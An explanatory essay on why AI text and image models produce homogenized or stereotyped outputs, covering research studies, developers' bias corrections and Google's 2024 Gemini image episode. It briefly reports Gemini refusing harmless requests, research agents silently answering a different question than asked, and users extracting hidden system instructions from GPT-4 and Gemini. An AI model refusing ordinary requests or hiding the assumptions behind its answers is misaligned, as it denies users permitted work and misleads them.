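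Before the training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. The method could also reduce variety. On programming problems, two of the models wrote more varied programs than people did, and the other two wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

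This seems to contradict Springer and colleagues, who found that more post-training examples made stories less varied. The results probably differ because a model learns the range of answers in its examples, which is narrow when thousands of them come from a few similar sources and matches a whole population's range when they come from that population. If so, training on examples does not inherently favor the typical answer, although the later training on preferences and rewards may.

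The surveys were an easy case because the questions had fixed options and thousands of people had already answered them. No such record exists for most requests, such as one for a bedtime story about a particular child's hamster. The ratio can also look right when the answers are wrong, since a model that reverses a 70/30 split still scores exactly 1. Training on too few examples can also make a model less varied. In the one model that started near the human level, the ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 before larger amounts of data brought it back down.

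## Why do outputs miss the context they were asked for?

An image model may draw pancakes for a user who wanted a breakfast of rice and grilled fish. This can happen for three reasons. The user may not have said where the breakfast is, so the model drew the kind most common in its training pictures. The user may have written "breakfast in Osaka", but the model linked breakfast to pancakes so strongly that the city made no difference. Or the training data may have included too few pictures of breakfasts from that place for the model to learn much about what they look like.

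These failures need different remedies. A clarifying question can supply a missing detail, but that doesn't help if the output doesn't reflect it. Adding more photographs of Osaka to the training data won't help when a user wants an image set in Osaka but never mentions the city.

### When nobody names the country

Users can see the default at a glance in the all-white wedding pictures described earlier. Legal advice is riskier because an answer based on another country's rules can look just like a correct one.

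Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short legal and administrative topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. None named a country. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded whose rules each one described.

With no added instructions, about 24% of the English answers described only American rules, and about 72% compared several countries or stayed general. Telling the models to answer "directly and concisely" hardly changed the American share, but telling them to give a single best answer raised it to 74.5%. With that last instruction, 53.3% of the Chinese answers described China's rules. All seven models showed the same tendency, whether American or Chinese companies had made them. A student from Shanghai who asks in Chinese about renting a flat in Toronto could therefore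 get an answer about Chinese law. The topics were bare phrases, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in real conversations.

The American default also appears in other languages. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as the emergency phone number, in 12 languages. Some American answers are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too, for example. The measure of bias therefore subtracts this overlap:

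US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected from overlap with local answers

In the 11 languages other than English, the average difference was 24 percentage points (50% − 26%). It ranged across models from about zero (Falcon 3) to 42 points (Grok 4).

The 24-point figure overstates how often a user would be misled, because the measure counts a response as American even if it lists several countries and labels each one. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which makes the response more cluttered than wrong. In another 8.7%, it gave an answer that fits the United States and only some of the countries where people speak the language. For example, 911 as the emergency number in reply to a question in Spanish is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. One model,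 asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

When countries share a language, answers in that language also favor some of them over others. Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than expected in the Spanish-language answers, and Honduras and Bolivia less often. Countries with larger populations were generally better represented.

Models have default cultural values as well as default laws. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared models' survey answers with six countries' profiles. When the prompt named no culture, GPT-5's answers were closest to the United States, at a distance of 87, compared with 187 to 255 for the other five countries. Answers from DeepSeek V3.1, made by a Chinese company, were also closer to the United States (52) than to China (258).

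Multiple-choice tests can miss a model's default to the norms of English-speaking countries. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three open models matched those norms better than other countries' norms by 22 to 26 points when they wrote freely, but by 11 points or less when they chose from a list. In the free answers, the gap was still at least 20 points when the prompt described the person's values without naming the country. Adding the country reduced it to between 6 and 7 points. A user in Jakarta can therefore get a mostly suitable answer by naming Indonesia, a step American users rarely need to take for their own country.

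### When an association overrides the prompt

Naming the detail in the prompt doesn't always work. Qwen-Image, for example, drew a man when asked for a woman mover. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem on a larger scale, testing whether stereotyped details in a picture of a worker persist when the prompt moves the worker to another setting.

The study used 92 occupations from an official American list, with 18 prompts for each. Some prompts gave no setting ("a photo of a baker"), while others added a place and activity that either suited the job or were unrelated to it. Four downloadable models (FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) each made ten images per prompt, 66,240 in total. GPT-5-mini then labeled each image on 30 attributes, including gender, clothing, objects and lighting.

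Gender hardly changed with the setting. Depending on the model, dancers were women in 98% to 100% of images and mechanics were men in 94% to 100%. Bakers had aprons in about a third of images and welders had gloves in about 30%, again with little difference between settings.

The aprons are better evidence than the gender figures that learned defaults override the requested setting. A park setting doesn't indicate whether a dancer is a man or a woman, so the same default can apply there as in a studio. But a baker far from any kitchen has no obvious reason to wear an apron.

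Kolli and colleagues also measured how concentrated each attribute was:

concentration = 1 − H / log(number of possible labels)

H is the entropy, with the same logarithm base as in the earlier sections. The score is 0 if every label is equally common and 1 if every image has the same label. When all the occupations were combined, the average score rose from 0.452 with no setting to 0.499 with an unrelated setting, but when each occupation was scored separately and the scores were then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

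An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model always draws chefs indoors and farmers outdoors. Each occupation scores 1, but the combined images are split evenly and score 0. If the prompts put both in a park, and 90% of each group appear outdoors, each occupation's score falls to 0.53 and the combined score rises to 0.53. The images of chefs and farmers have become more alike, but neither stereotype has become stronger.

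Kolli and colleagues conclude that unrelated settings pull different occupations toward a shared default. The example suggests a more benign possibility, that the model is partly following the prompt. The combined score rose most for attributes of the scene, where following the prompt would have the most effect.

Changing the wording, place or activity made no significant difference to 93% of the links between occupations and labels, but the test would have missed many real changes because the average label appeared in only about 1% of images. The labels seem fairly reliable, since three people checked 1,200 images and their consensus matched GPT-5-mini's labels about 83% of the time. A larger limitation is that the researchers left out settings that depend on a particular culture, so the experiment can't show what happens with a prompt like "a baker in Lahore".

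Naming a culture in the prompt can also change the output without making it match that culture. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, when the prompt specified Japan, GPT-5's distance from the American profile grew from 87 to 318, but its distance from the Japanese profile barely changed, from 255 to 253. Its answers ended up closest to India's. DeepSeek V3.1's distance from the Japanese profile fell from 252 to 98, so at least one model of the time could adapt to the prompt much better.

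### Recognizably local, and still a cliché

People who know a place are the best judges of whether an output fits it. For *TALES* (Bhagat, Dave and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 regions of India checked stories that six models wrote about characters with various Indian identities. They found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of the stories. Errors were more common in languages with less training text and in stories set on the outskirts of cities.

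A shortage of data explains only part of that pattern. Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotations into a quiz for the models. According to the summary in *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), most of the errors did not come from missing facts. The models could often give the right fact when asked for it directly but failed to use it in a story. *The Culture Within* found something similar. When the prompt named a country and a model chose the documented behavior from a list, its open-ended answer matched that behavior only 65% to 81% of the time. Picking from a list is easier than recalling, so these comparisons may overstate what the models have learned. The data shortage could also be worse for places with less written about them than India.

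Image models often get wrong the details that identify a place. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), a participant in Pakistan complained, "Everyone has beards in these photos". An Indian participant pointed out head coverings that people no longer wear, and a Sri Lankan saw Chinese-looking lanterns in a picture of the Sinhalese new year. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) describes exaggerated use of kitenge, a patterned cloth, in pictures of Uganda, and scenes of South Korea that resembled television dramas. In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), participants in Ghana, Nigeria and India said that image models made ordinary local streets and homes look poor and dirty.

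The details that best distinguish a place from everywhere else may be uncommon in daily life there. A kitenge dress makes a picture recognizably Ugandan, but plenty of people in Kampala wear jeans, which don't identify the city.

The guidance scale could make this worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that traditional dress appears in 20% of the training pictures captioned "a Ugandan woman" and in 2% of all pictures of women. The odds of traditional dress are then 0.25 with the prompt and about 0.02 without it. By the approximate formula given earlier, a guidance setting of w = 1 would raise the odds to 0.25² / 0.02, or about 3 to 1, so three-quarters of the women would wear traditional dress. Nobody has shown that guidance caused the clichés in the studies above. Captions probably contribute too, since people are more likely to mention a nationality when the picture is about national culture.

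The clichés also override other parts of the prompt. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) compared images of people from different countries doing the same activities, such as cooking, hiking and playing tennis. Stable Diffusion showed Americans and Britons in clothes suited to the activity, but showed people from many countries in Africa, Asia and the Pacific in much the same traditional clothing whatever they were doing.

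Annotators for *CulturalFrames* (2025) found stereotyped traditions and religious practices in pictures of Asian countries, but had trouble finding anything country-specific in pictures of European and South American countries.

A story can be both stereotyped and conventional. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, using prompts that named only the nationality. The national symbols changed with the nationality, but most of the stories had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing a community event.

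Kiden and colleagues found that local judges sometimes disagree, within communities as well as between them. This is unsurprising for a subject like a birthday party in Nigeria, because no single picture could be the correct one.

### Are some groups described as more alike than others?

If a model relies on a few familiar details for some groups but not for others, its descriptions of people in those groups should be more alike. Researchers call this *homogeneity bias*. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) found it in ChatGPT, whose texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans. Its texts about women were also slightly more alike than its texts about men.

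Most of this work relies on embedding models to measure similarity, and those models may have biases of their own. A follow-up, *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), avoided them by having the model complete prompts with single words. The measure is:

probability of differentiation = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of completions that use word i, so the measure is the chance that two random completions differ, or one minus the match rate from the previous section. On this measure the bias was "brittle", or inconsistent. Comparing single words could miss a sameness that appears only in longer texts, but this finding still makes the bias less certain.

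*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found modest support for the difference between women and men using another measure, which compared the words in each pair of stories without a neural embedding model. In most of the models, stories written from stereotypically female traits were slightly more alike than those written from stereotypically male ones. The prompts specified traits, so the test doesn't show that any story about a woman would be more conventional.

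One possible cause, proposed by Lee and Jeon in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (January 2025), is that models choose words from a narrower distribution when writing about marginalized groups. They showed four models computer-generated faces and asked for short stories. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 had slightly less uncertainty about the next word when the face was Black or female, but the pattern did not hold across all four models.

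*Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models and reversed the conclusion of the paper's earlier version. Five of the six models wrote more similar texts about Black people than about White people, and five wrote more similar texts about women than about men. Differences in uncertainty about the next word explained very little of either gap.

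The reversal is a problem for the idea that stereotypes and clichés both come from concentrated output, at least if concentration means that the model picks each word from a narrower range of likely options. The model's subject matter could still be concentrated. For example, it might word a story about overcoming hardship in a hundred ways and use that theme for most of its Black characters. Lee and Jeon's measure of uncertainty would not necessarily detect this.

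### Guess, offer variants or ask?

A model that lacks a detail can guess it, cover several possibilities or ask the user, and most models guess. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. The models typically answered over 95% of the time, and none asked a clarifying question in more than about 5% of its responses to ambiguous questions.

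When Su and Cardie instead asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most correctly flagged many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But they also flagged many clear questions, so this is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often.

Newer systems still guess when a question leaves out context. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents (programs that search the web and write long reports), one of which used GPT-5.4. The researchers removed details such as the place or period from the questions, then judged the reports by how well they answered the original versions. The reports generally got worse, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. Checking the sources would therefore not reveal that a report had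 answered a different question. In most cases the agents showed no sign of detecting that anything was missing.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite research in which models were three times less likely than people to seek clarification. But people also guess instead of asking. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people working on a shared task rarely asked about ambiguous wording. Speakers often seemed to leave the wording vague to be brief, and spelling it out would not have helped.

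Whether a default is reasonable depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong guess would do. In simple terms, asking is worth the trouble when:

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Here p is the chance that the default fits. Suppose the default is right for 75% of users, and answering a question takes 20 seconds. If a wrong breakfast picture costs ten seconds to correct, guessing wastes 2.5 seconds on average and the model should just draw something. If an answer about the wrong country's unemployment rules wastes four hours, guessing wastes an hour on average and the model should ask. (All the numbers are invented.)

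An average doesn't show that the same 25% of users get the wrong answer every time, and these users may be the least able to notice. Wang and Suresh make this point about newcomers who don't yet know a country's institutions. A default is easier to defend when users can see and change it, as they usually can with a picture but often can't with an answer about a tax deadline.

Offering variants avoids the delay of asking the user a question. It suits pictures because a user can compare four breakfasts in a few seconds. It works less well with dozens of possibilities, because the model must still choose which to include. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that post-training made models list more answers to each question. The answers then covered countries that share a language more evenly, but the American answer also became more common because the lists so often included the United States.

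A model can also guess and state its assumption. For questions about law and public services, Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location, or at least stating at the start which country an answer covers. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, reports that stated an assumption generally lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed no gap. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, since agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large. It also lets the user see if the assumption is wrong, a benefit the quality scores did not measure.

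Developers can train models to ask more questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including instructions that were already clear. The questions also have to be good. In *LHAW* (2026), which removed details from long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. The Gemini models more often asked for too little, in 31% of such trials. Across all the models, agents asked for too little clarification in 26% of trials with questions, but in 48% of those where they failed the task.

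## Can stereotypes be corrected without creating new distortions?

Suppose a developer in the invented country, where women are 48% of scientists, wants its image model to match that figure. It can change the training pictures, train the finished model further, edit the numbers the model computes from a prompt, or add words to prompts without telling users. It can also let users name the sex they want. All of these methods can reduce a stereotype, but they differ in how precisely they control the result and in what else they change.

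### Changing the training pictures

If women appear in 30% of the training pictures of scientists, the developer can use each picture of a woman about 2.2 times as often as each picture of a man, so that women make up about 48% of the scientists shown during training. But this adds no new pictures of women. If many of the originals are stock photos of the same few women holding a flask, the model mainly learns those photos more thoroughly.

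Balancing several traits at once takes far more photographs than balancing one. Two sexes, seven racial groups and five age ranges make 70 combinations for one occupation and 10,500 for 150 occupations, and some combinations will have hardly any photographs. Filling those gaps with new photographs costs money. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reports that Adobe paid photographers to shoot thousands of pictures for its Firefly image generator, but describes other companies as unlikely to do the same.

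Smith and colleagues add that retraining a large image model from scratch is often too expensive, and that removing data can make the model worse at other subjects. Training data with the right proportions would not guarantee the same proportions in the output, because captions and the guidance scale also affect the result.

Choosing the examples has worked on a small scale for text, in the survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues. But the method required thousands of real answers to the same kind of question, and developers of image models usually have nothing comparable.

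### Post-training with sets of pictures

Ordinary preference training can't easily correct a skew, because raters compare one picture with another, and there is nothing wrong with a single picture of a male doctor. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) compares whole sets of pictures instead. The paper worked with SDXL, which drew only 6 women in 100 pictures of doctors and none in 100 pictures of engineers.

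SDXL would almost never produce a balanced set from a plain prompt, so Li and colleagues asked for identities by name, such as "female engineer" and "Asian male engineer". They treated this mixed set as better than the set from the plain prompt, and gave all the pictures the plain caption for training. Training then made pictures in the better set more probable and those in the other set less probable. Suppose the better set has 50 women and 50 men, and the other has 6 women and 94 men. Training would raise the probability of 50 pictures of women and lower that of 6, while raising the probability of 50 pictures of men and lowering that of 94. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

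Li and colleagues tested the result on 10,000 pictures from 100 new prompts. The distance from an ideal distribution, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.417 to 0.184 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.258 for race. If the score covers all prompts together and the ideal is an even split, the gender split went from about 79/21 to 63/37, which is still clearly uneven. A pooled score can also improve while pictures of individual occupations still show mostly one gender or race.

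Quality fell only slightly. When a prompt named a sex or race, 98.0% of the pictures matched it, down from 99.8%. On ordinary prompts written by users, the model did slightly worse on two of four quality measures. A simpler method, which trained SDXL on the mixed sets without comparing them with anything, reduced the gender score only to 0.307 and produced pictures that fit their prompts far less well.

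A more serious problem comes from assuming that every prompt is open unless it names a sex or race. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about "the president of the United States", and that the difficulty is greater for a president in the 1800s. They left such prompts out of the experiment, so they didn't test whether the corrected model would depict a US president in 1850 as a woman.

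### Editing the model's internal numbers

An image model's text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a developer can edit this list before the image model uses it. One method estimates a direction for gender by comparing the numbers for phrases such as "a man" and "a woman". It then removes that direction from the numbers for an occupation:

new numbers = v − (v · g) g

Here v is the list of numbers for the occupation, g is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and v · g measures how far the occupation leans in that direction. Suppose the list for "doctor" has only two numbers, (0.3, 0.9), and the first records gender. The edit changes the list to (0, 0.9).

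Removing the gender lean from a prompt's representation doesn't make half the doctors in the images women. The image model may still have learned that people in white coats are usually men. Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that edits like this one hide the gender bias in word representations without removing it. The developer also has to preserve gender when a prompt asks for it, or the edit would remove the meaning of "woman" from "a woman doctor".

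Other methods act while the image is forming. The software checks the unfinished image and, if it is drifting toward the sex the model usually depicts, pushes it toward a target. This can give finer control, but Smith and colleagues note that the extra calculation at every step makes generation much slower. The software would probably also have to intervene early, because Roos and colleagues found that their models set the color of a digit's background while the image was still mostly noise.

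It is hard to tell how well any of this editing works, because Smith and colleagues found no standard benchmark for corrections and the code for some important methods isn't public. They want future tests to measure image quality, how closely images follow the prompt, performance on unfamiliar subjects and side effects, as well as the reduction in bias. If tests measured only bias, a method that halved a gender gap by producing blurry images of people would score well.

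### Adding words the user doesn't see

OpenAI took a simpler approach in July 2022. When a prompt for its DALL·E 2 image generator described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter", the system inserted terms such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" before the image model received the prompt, according to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024).

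Adding a trait to the prompt gives the developer nearly exact control over proportions, which training doesn't. Image models usually follow a prompt that names a trait. In Li and colleagues' tests, SDXL did so 99.8% of the time. The developer in the invented country could add "woman" to a random 48% of requests for a scientist and "man" to the rest, and get very close to 48% women. The method also works on a finished model and takes almost no extra computation. It fails when the model doesn't follow the added word, as when Qwen-Image drew men for "a woman mover".

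The developer has to choose the proportions, though, and can choose crudely. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that a researcher extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. Under these instructions, the model had to give the people in its image descriptions different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". No country or profession has equal numbers of people from every ancestry on such a list. The rule was reportedly gone by the next month.

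Automatically rewriting prompts can also hinder users who know what they want. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of that advantage. The experiment measured the effect of rewriting in general, not of adding demographic terms, and any unrequested detail is likely to hurt in such a task.

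### Gemini's soldiers

In early February 2024, Google gave its chatbot, Gemini, the ability to generate images of people. Users soon found that it drew people of color as German soldiers of 1943, American founding fathers and medieval British kings. It also refused some requests for images of white people. Google paused the feature on February 22.

Gemini seems to have done much the same as DALL·E 2. Ars Technica reported that it apparently inserted terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into prompts, and Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* describes a user who got Gemini to reveal instructions that added ethnicities. Google did not confirm this when The Washington Post asked. In the Post's report, carried by Anchorage Daily News (2024), the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell suggested that "portrait of a chef" might have become "portrait of a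 chef who is Indigenous". She also suggested that Google might have ranked finished pictures by skin tone and favored darker ones.

If the system inserted terms into prompts, that would explain the soldiers. "A 1943 German soldier" doesn't specify a race, so a rule that checks only for missing words would add a term such as "South Asian". The image model would then follow that term, because it usually gives an explicit word more weight than a historical association. The rule would handle a prompt for someone walking a dog the same way, even though the date and the army largely determine what the soldier should look like.

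Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* the day after the pause. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had separately become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not mention hidden terms. Jack Krawczyk, Google's product lead for Gemini, said the company would keep showing a range of people for open-ended prompts and adjust the system for historical ones.

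By January 2026, Google's image generators were producing pictures of people again. Nearly all the people in the images Balestrio got from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image were white, so there was no sign of a rule that adds ethnicities at random.

A list of historical exceptions would fix the soldiers but not every failure of this sort, because a request can determine a detail in other ways. Popular AI mentions a user in 2022 whose storyboard character changed ethnicity from one picture to the next, even though the earlier pictures had established it. In another complaint, a developer asked for a picture of a girl named Kate making pizza with her friends, and the rewritten prompt gave the children five different ethnic identities. The developer wanted to leave ethnicity out of the prompt and couldn't, though nothing in the picture was false. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how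 often this happens.

A better rule would vary a detail only if the prompt, the setting and the earlier conversation leave it open. Applying that rule takes judgment about the world, so it requires a capable language model rather than a list of words. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was "solvable but it will be a lot of work".

#### Can both errors fall together?

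OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is evidence that a model can show more varied people by default without making more historical mistakes. OpenAI compared DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o's built-in image generator, making 20 images per prompt. The first four rows cover prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and the last covers prompts where OpenAI expected no variation, such as "The founding fathers".

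| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one racial group | 52% | 85% |
| Images with the expected traits | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o did better in every row. But the models are different, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of any one correction. Its tests of historical accuracy may also have been easy, since the newer model scored close to the maximum.

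Gender balance improved only slightly. If every picture had a 21% chance of showing a woman, whatever the prompt, only about 1% of prompts would produce 20 people of the same gender, but 54% did. Most of the women must therefore have come from a minority of prompts, while many other prompts still produced only men. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to post-training.

#### What developers disclose now

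According to Popular AI, OpenAI's developer documentation states that one of its interfaces automatically revises image prompts and returns the revised text in a field called "revised_prompt". A programmer can read that field to see whether "a doctor" became "a female doctor". This shows that prompts are rewritten, but not which demographic rules, if any, guide the changes.

Two later OpenAI reports, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, contain test results for violent, sexual and other prohibited content but no figures like those in the table above. OpenAI may have repeated the tests behind that table without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell whether the gender gap has closed.

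OpenAI also gave almost no details about its work on reducing bias in Sora, its video generator. In a WIRED report archived by the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson said that the company studies changes to training data and to users' prompts. In its documentation for Sora, OpenAI warns that "overcorrections can be equally harmful".

### Leaving it to the user

Users can specify the detail they want in the prompt. This is the most reliable method for a single picture, and it doesn't impose a target chosen by someone else. But users have to notice that something is missing, and a person who asks for one engineer has no reason to suspect a pattern. Smith and colleagues object that this makes users responsible for fairness and leaves the model unchanged. Specifying one trait can also introduce others. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" produced mostly white women with blonde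 hair.

Asking for a woman engineer works better than making a general request for fairness, though the general request is easier to write. Le Jeune and colleagues found that general requests made little difference to the harmful associations in the stories they collected, and Wang and colleagues found that such requests can lead a model to deny real differences between groups.

### When a model avoids the choice

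Text models can leave out a character's gender, which image models mostly can't do. This seems like a safe correction, since a story that calls a bear "it" assumes nothing about the bear's gender. In a study for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness in computing, Finkley and colleagues at the University of Washington tested the effect of leaving gender out.

Six models continued a story in up to three sentences. In the opening, a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit says "I must go to the river", or to a farm, kitchen or store. Fifty attempts for each combination of animal, place and temperature produced 23,800 stories. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal.

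The human responses come from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), for which about 1,300 readers completed almost the same story. The animals in the readers' stories always went to the river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories.

| The animal is | People, river | Models, river | Models, all places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or without a pronoun | 46.7% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
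| Male | 39.8% | 31.6% | 40.6% |
| Female | 13.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The readers leaned toward male animals too. Male animals are also more common in children's books. The Pudding found that 66% of more than 800 animal characters were male and 31% female. The readers volunteered through a data journalism site, so they don't represent the public, but the difference between 13.4% and 2.8% is too large for that alone to explain.

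#### How neutrality removes a group

Neutral wording can remove a group if a model uses it mostly where that group would have appeared, as happened with the cats. People left 53% of cats neutral, while the models left 82% neutral across all four places. Among cats given a gender, the female share was similar, at roughly 38% in the models' stories and 34% in people's. Female cats were rarer in the models' stories because the models seldom gave cats a gender. Birds, which people also associate with females, were neutral 96% of the time.

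The pattern was different for dogs, which the models left neutral only about a third of the time, compared with 43% in people's stories. The models made just 19 of 3,400 dogs female, while people made 12.7% female. Neutrality therefore can't explain why the models wrote so few female dogs; when they chose a gender, they almost always wrote "he".

Neutrality explains only part of the drop in female animals. About a quarter of the animals that people gave a gender were female. If the models had kept that ratio and only written "it" more often, about 9% of the animals in their river stories would have been female, rather than 2.8%. Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality amplifies the bias toward males. In the river stories, neutrality came with a smaller share of males too, but that share fell by about a fifth, while the share of females fell by about four-fifths.

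The models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the highest share of female animals, 3.8%, and was the only model with at least one female of every species. Mistral Medium produced nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.1, was more skewed than its older one, GPT-4o, producing 65% males compared with 40%.

#### Is the neutrality deliberate?

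Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to use neutral wording to avoid bias. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, calls this "our hypothesis" in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), and notes that researchers can examine these mostly proprietary models only from outside.

Fairness training may not be why the models call animals "it". The word is ordinary English for an animal, and 17% of The Pudding's readers used "it" without any such training. Finkley and colleagues also chose animals partly because they expected developers to have made no special corrections for them, though fairness training on stories about people could still have carried over to animals. Researchers can check this with Olmo 3, the most neutral of the six models, because its developers have published copies from each stage of training.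 If the base model writes "he" and "she" much more often than the finished assistant, post-training probably caused the difference, though that wouldn't prove that anybody intended it.

Finkley and colleagues recommend that developers spread genders more evenly across characters instead of leaving gender out. That would bring back female animals, and some neutral ones could remain. But someone would have to decide how many bears should be female, and population data can't determine the right number.

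### Does every correction impose the developer's values?

Many critics of Gemini objected to more than the historical errors. They thought that a company that adjusts who appears in its pictures is imposing its politics on people who only asked for a picture. This objection has some merit. Smith and colleagues point out that aiming for equal shares assumes that equal shares are fair, and that matching the workforce also rests on a value judgment. Users usually can't see or change that judgment.

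The reply is that leaving the defaults alone is also a choice, because the developer has already chosen the training pictures, the people who rate answers and the sampling settings. Roos and colleagues could make one trained model's output either more or less skewed than its training data by changing only the sampling settings. A developer therefore has no untouched, neutral output to go back to.

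This reply is a convincing answer to the claim that uncorrected output is free of values, but it doesn't justify any particular correction. The developer still needs a reason for choosing 48% women over 50%. A hidden change deserves more suspicion than a visible one, because users can't object to a rule they don't know about. The case for correction is strongest when the request really leaves the detail open, the service shows what it added, and the user can remove it.

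Overcorrection also attracts much more attention than uncorrected stereotypes. One picture of a Black Nazi soldier can reveal a bad correction, and anyone can share it. When a model draws 100 male engineers in a row, no single picture shows the problem, so someone has to count. A company that responds mainly to public complaints will therefore tend to correct too little. Publishing test results for both open and historical prompts, as OpenAI did in 2025, would make uncorrected stereotypes easier to see.

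Another answer is to stop looking for one set of defaults that suits everyone. After the Gemini episode, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called for a "free and diverse set of AI assistants", comparing them to a free press. Platformer expected chatbots to learn individual users' preferences, but acknowledged that showing people more of what they want to see could have good or bad effects. Personalization could preserve stereotypes, since a user who expects every surgeon to be a man would presumably still be shown male surgeons.

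In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI described a more modest version, with the eventual goal of fitting the defaults to the user's location. If a user in Lagos asked for "a doctor", the location would determine much of the doctor's likely appearance and that of the hospital. It wouldn't determine whether the doctor should be a woman, unless OpenAI also decided that the pictures should match Nigeria's medical workforce.

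## What do these outputs do to people and to later models?

An audit can establish that a model draws only male engineers, but only experiments on people can show whether seeing the pictures changes how they think about engineers or whom they hire. So far, the evidence is strongest for effects on choices people make while looking at a model's advice, and much weaker for effects on beliefs that persist afterwards.

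### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 American adults screen résumés for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable.

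Participants had no help in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations labeled as coming from an AI system, though the researchers had set them in advance. Some recommendations were neutral, and some favored only one group. Others favored White candidates about as strongly as three real language models had when ranking similar résumés, or favored non-White candidates to the same degree.

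Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose either two White people and one non-White person or the reverse. The table shows how often participants chose more White than non-White people.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning White, like the real models | 75% | 70% |
| Leaning non-White to the same degree | 25% | 23% |
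| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

The University of Washington's announcement, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), highlights a figure of 90%, which is easy to misread as the share of interviews that went to White people. Participants who followed the advice still had to pick one person from the other group. The effect was still large. For high-status jobs, recommending only White candidates lowered a suitable non-White candidate's chance of an interview from about 75% to 55% and raised a White candidate's from about 75% to 95%.

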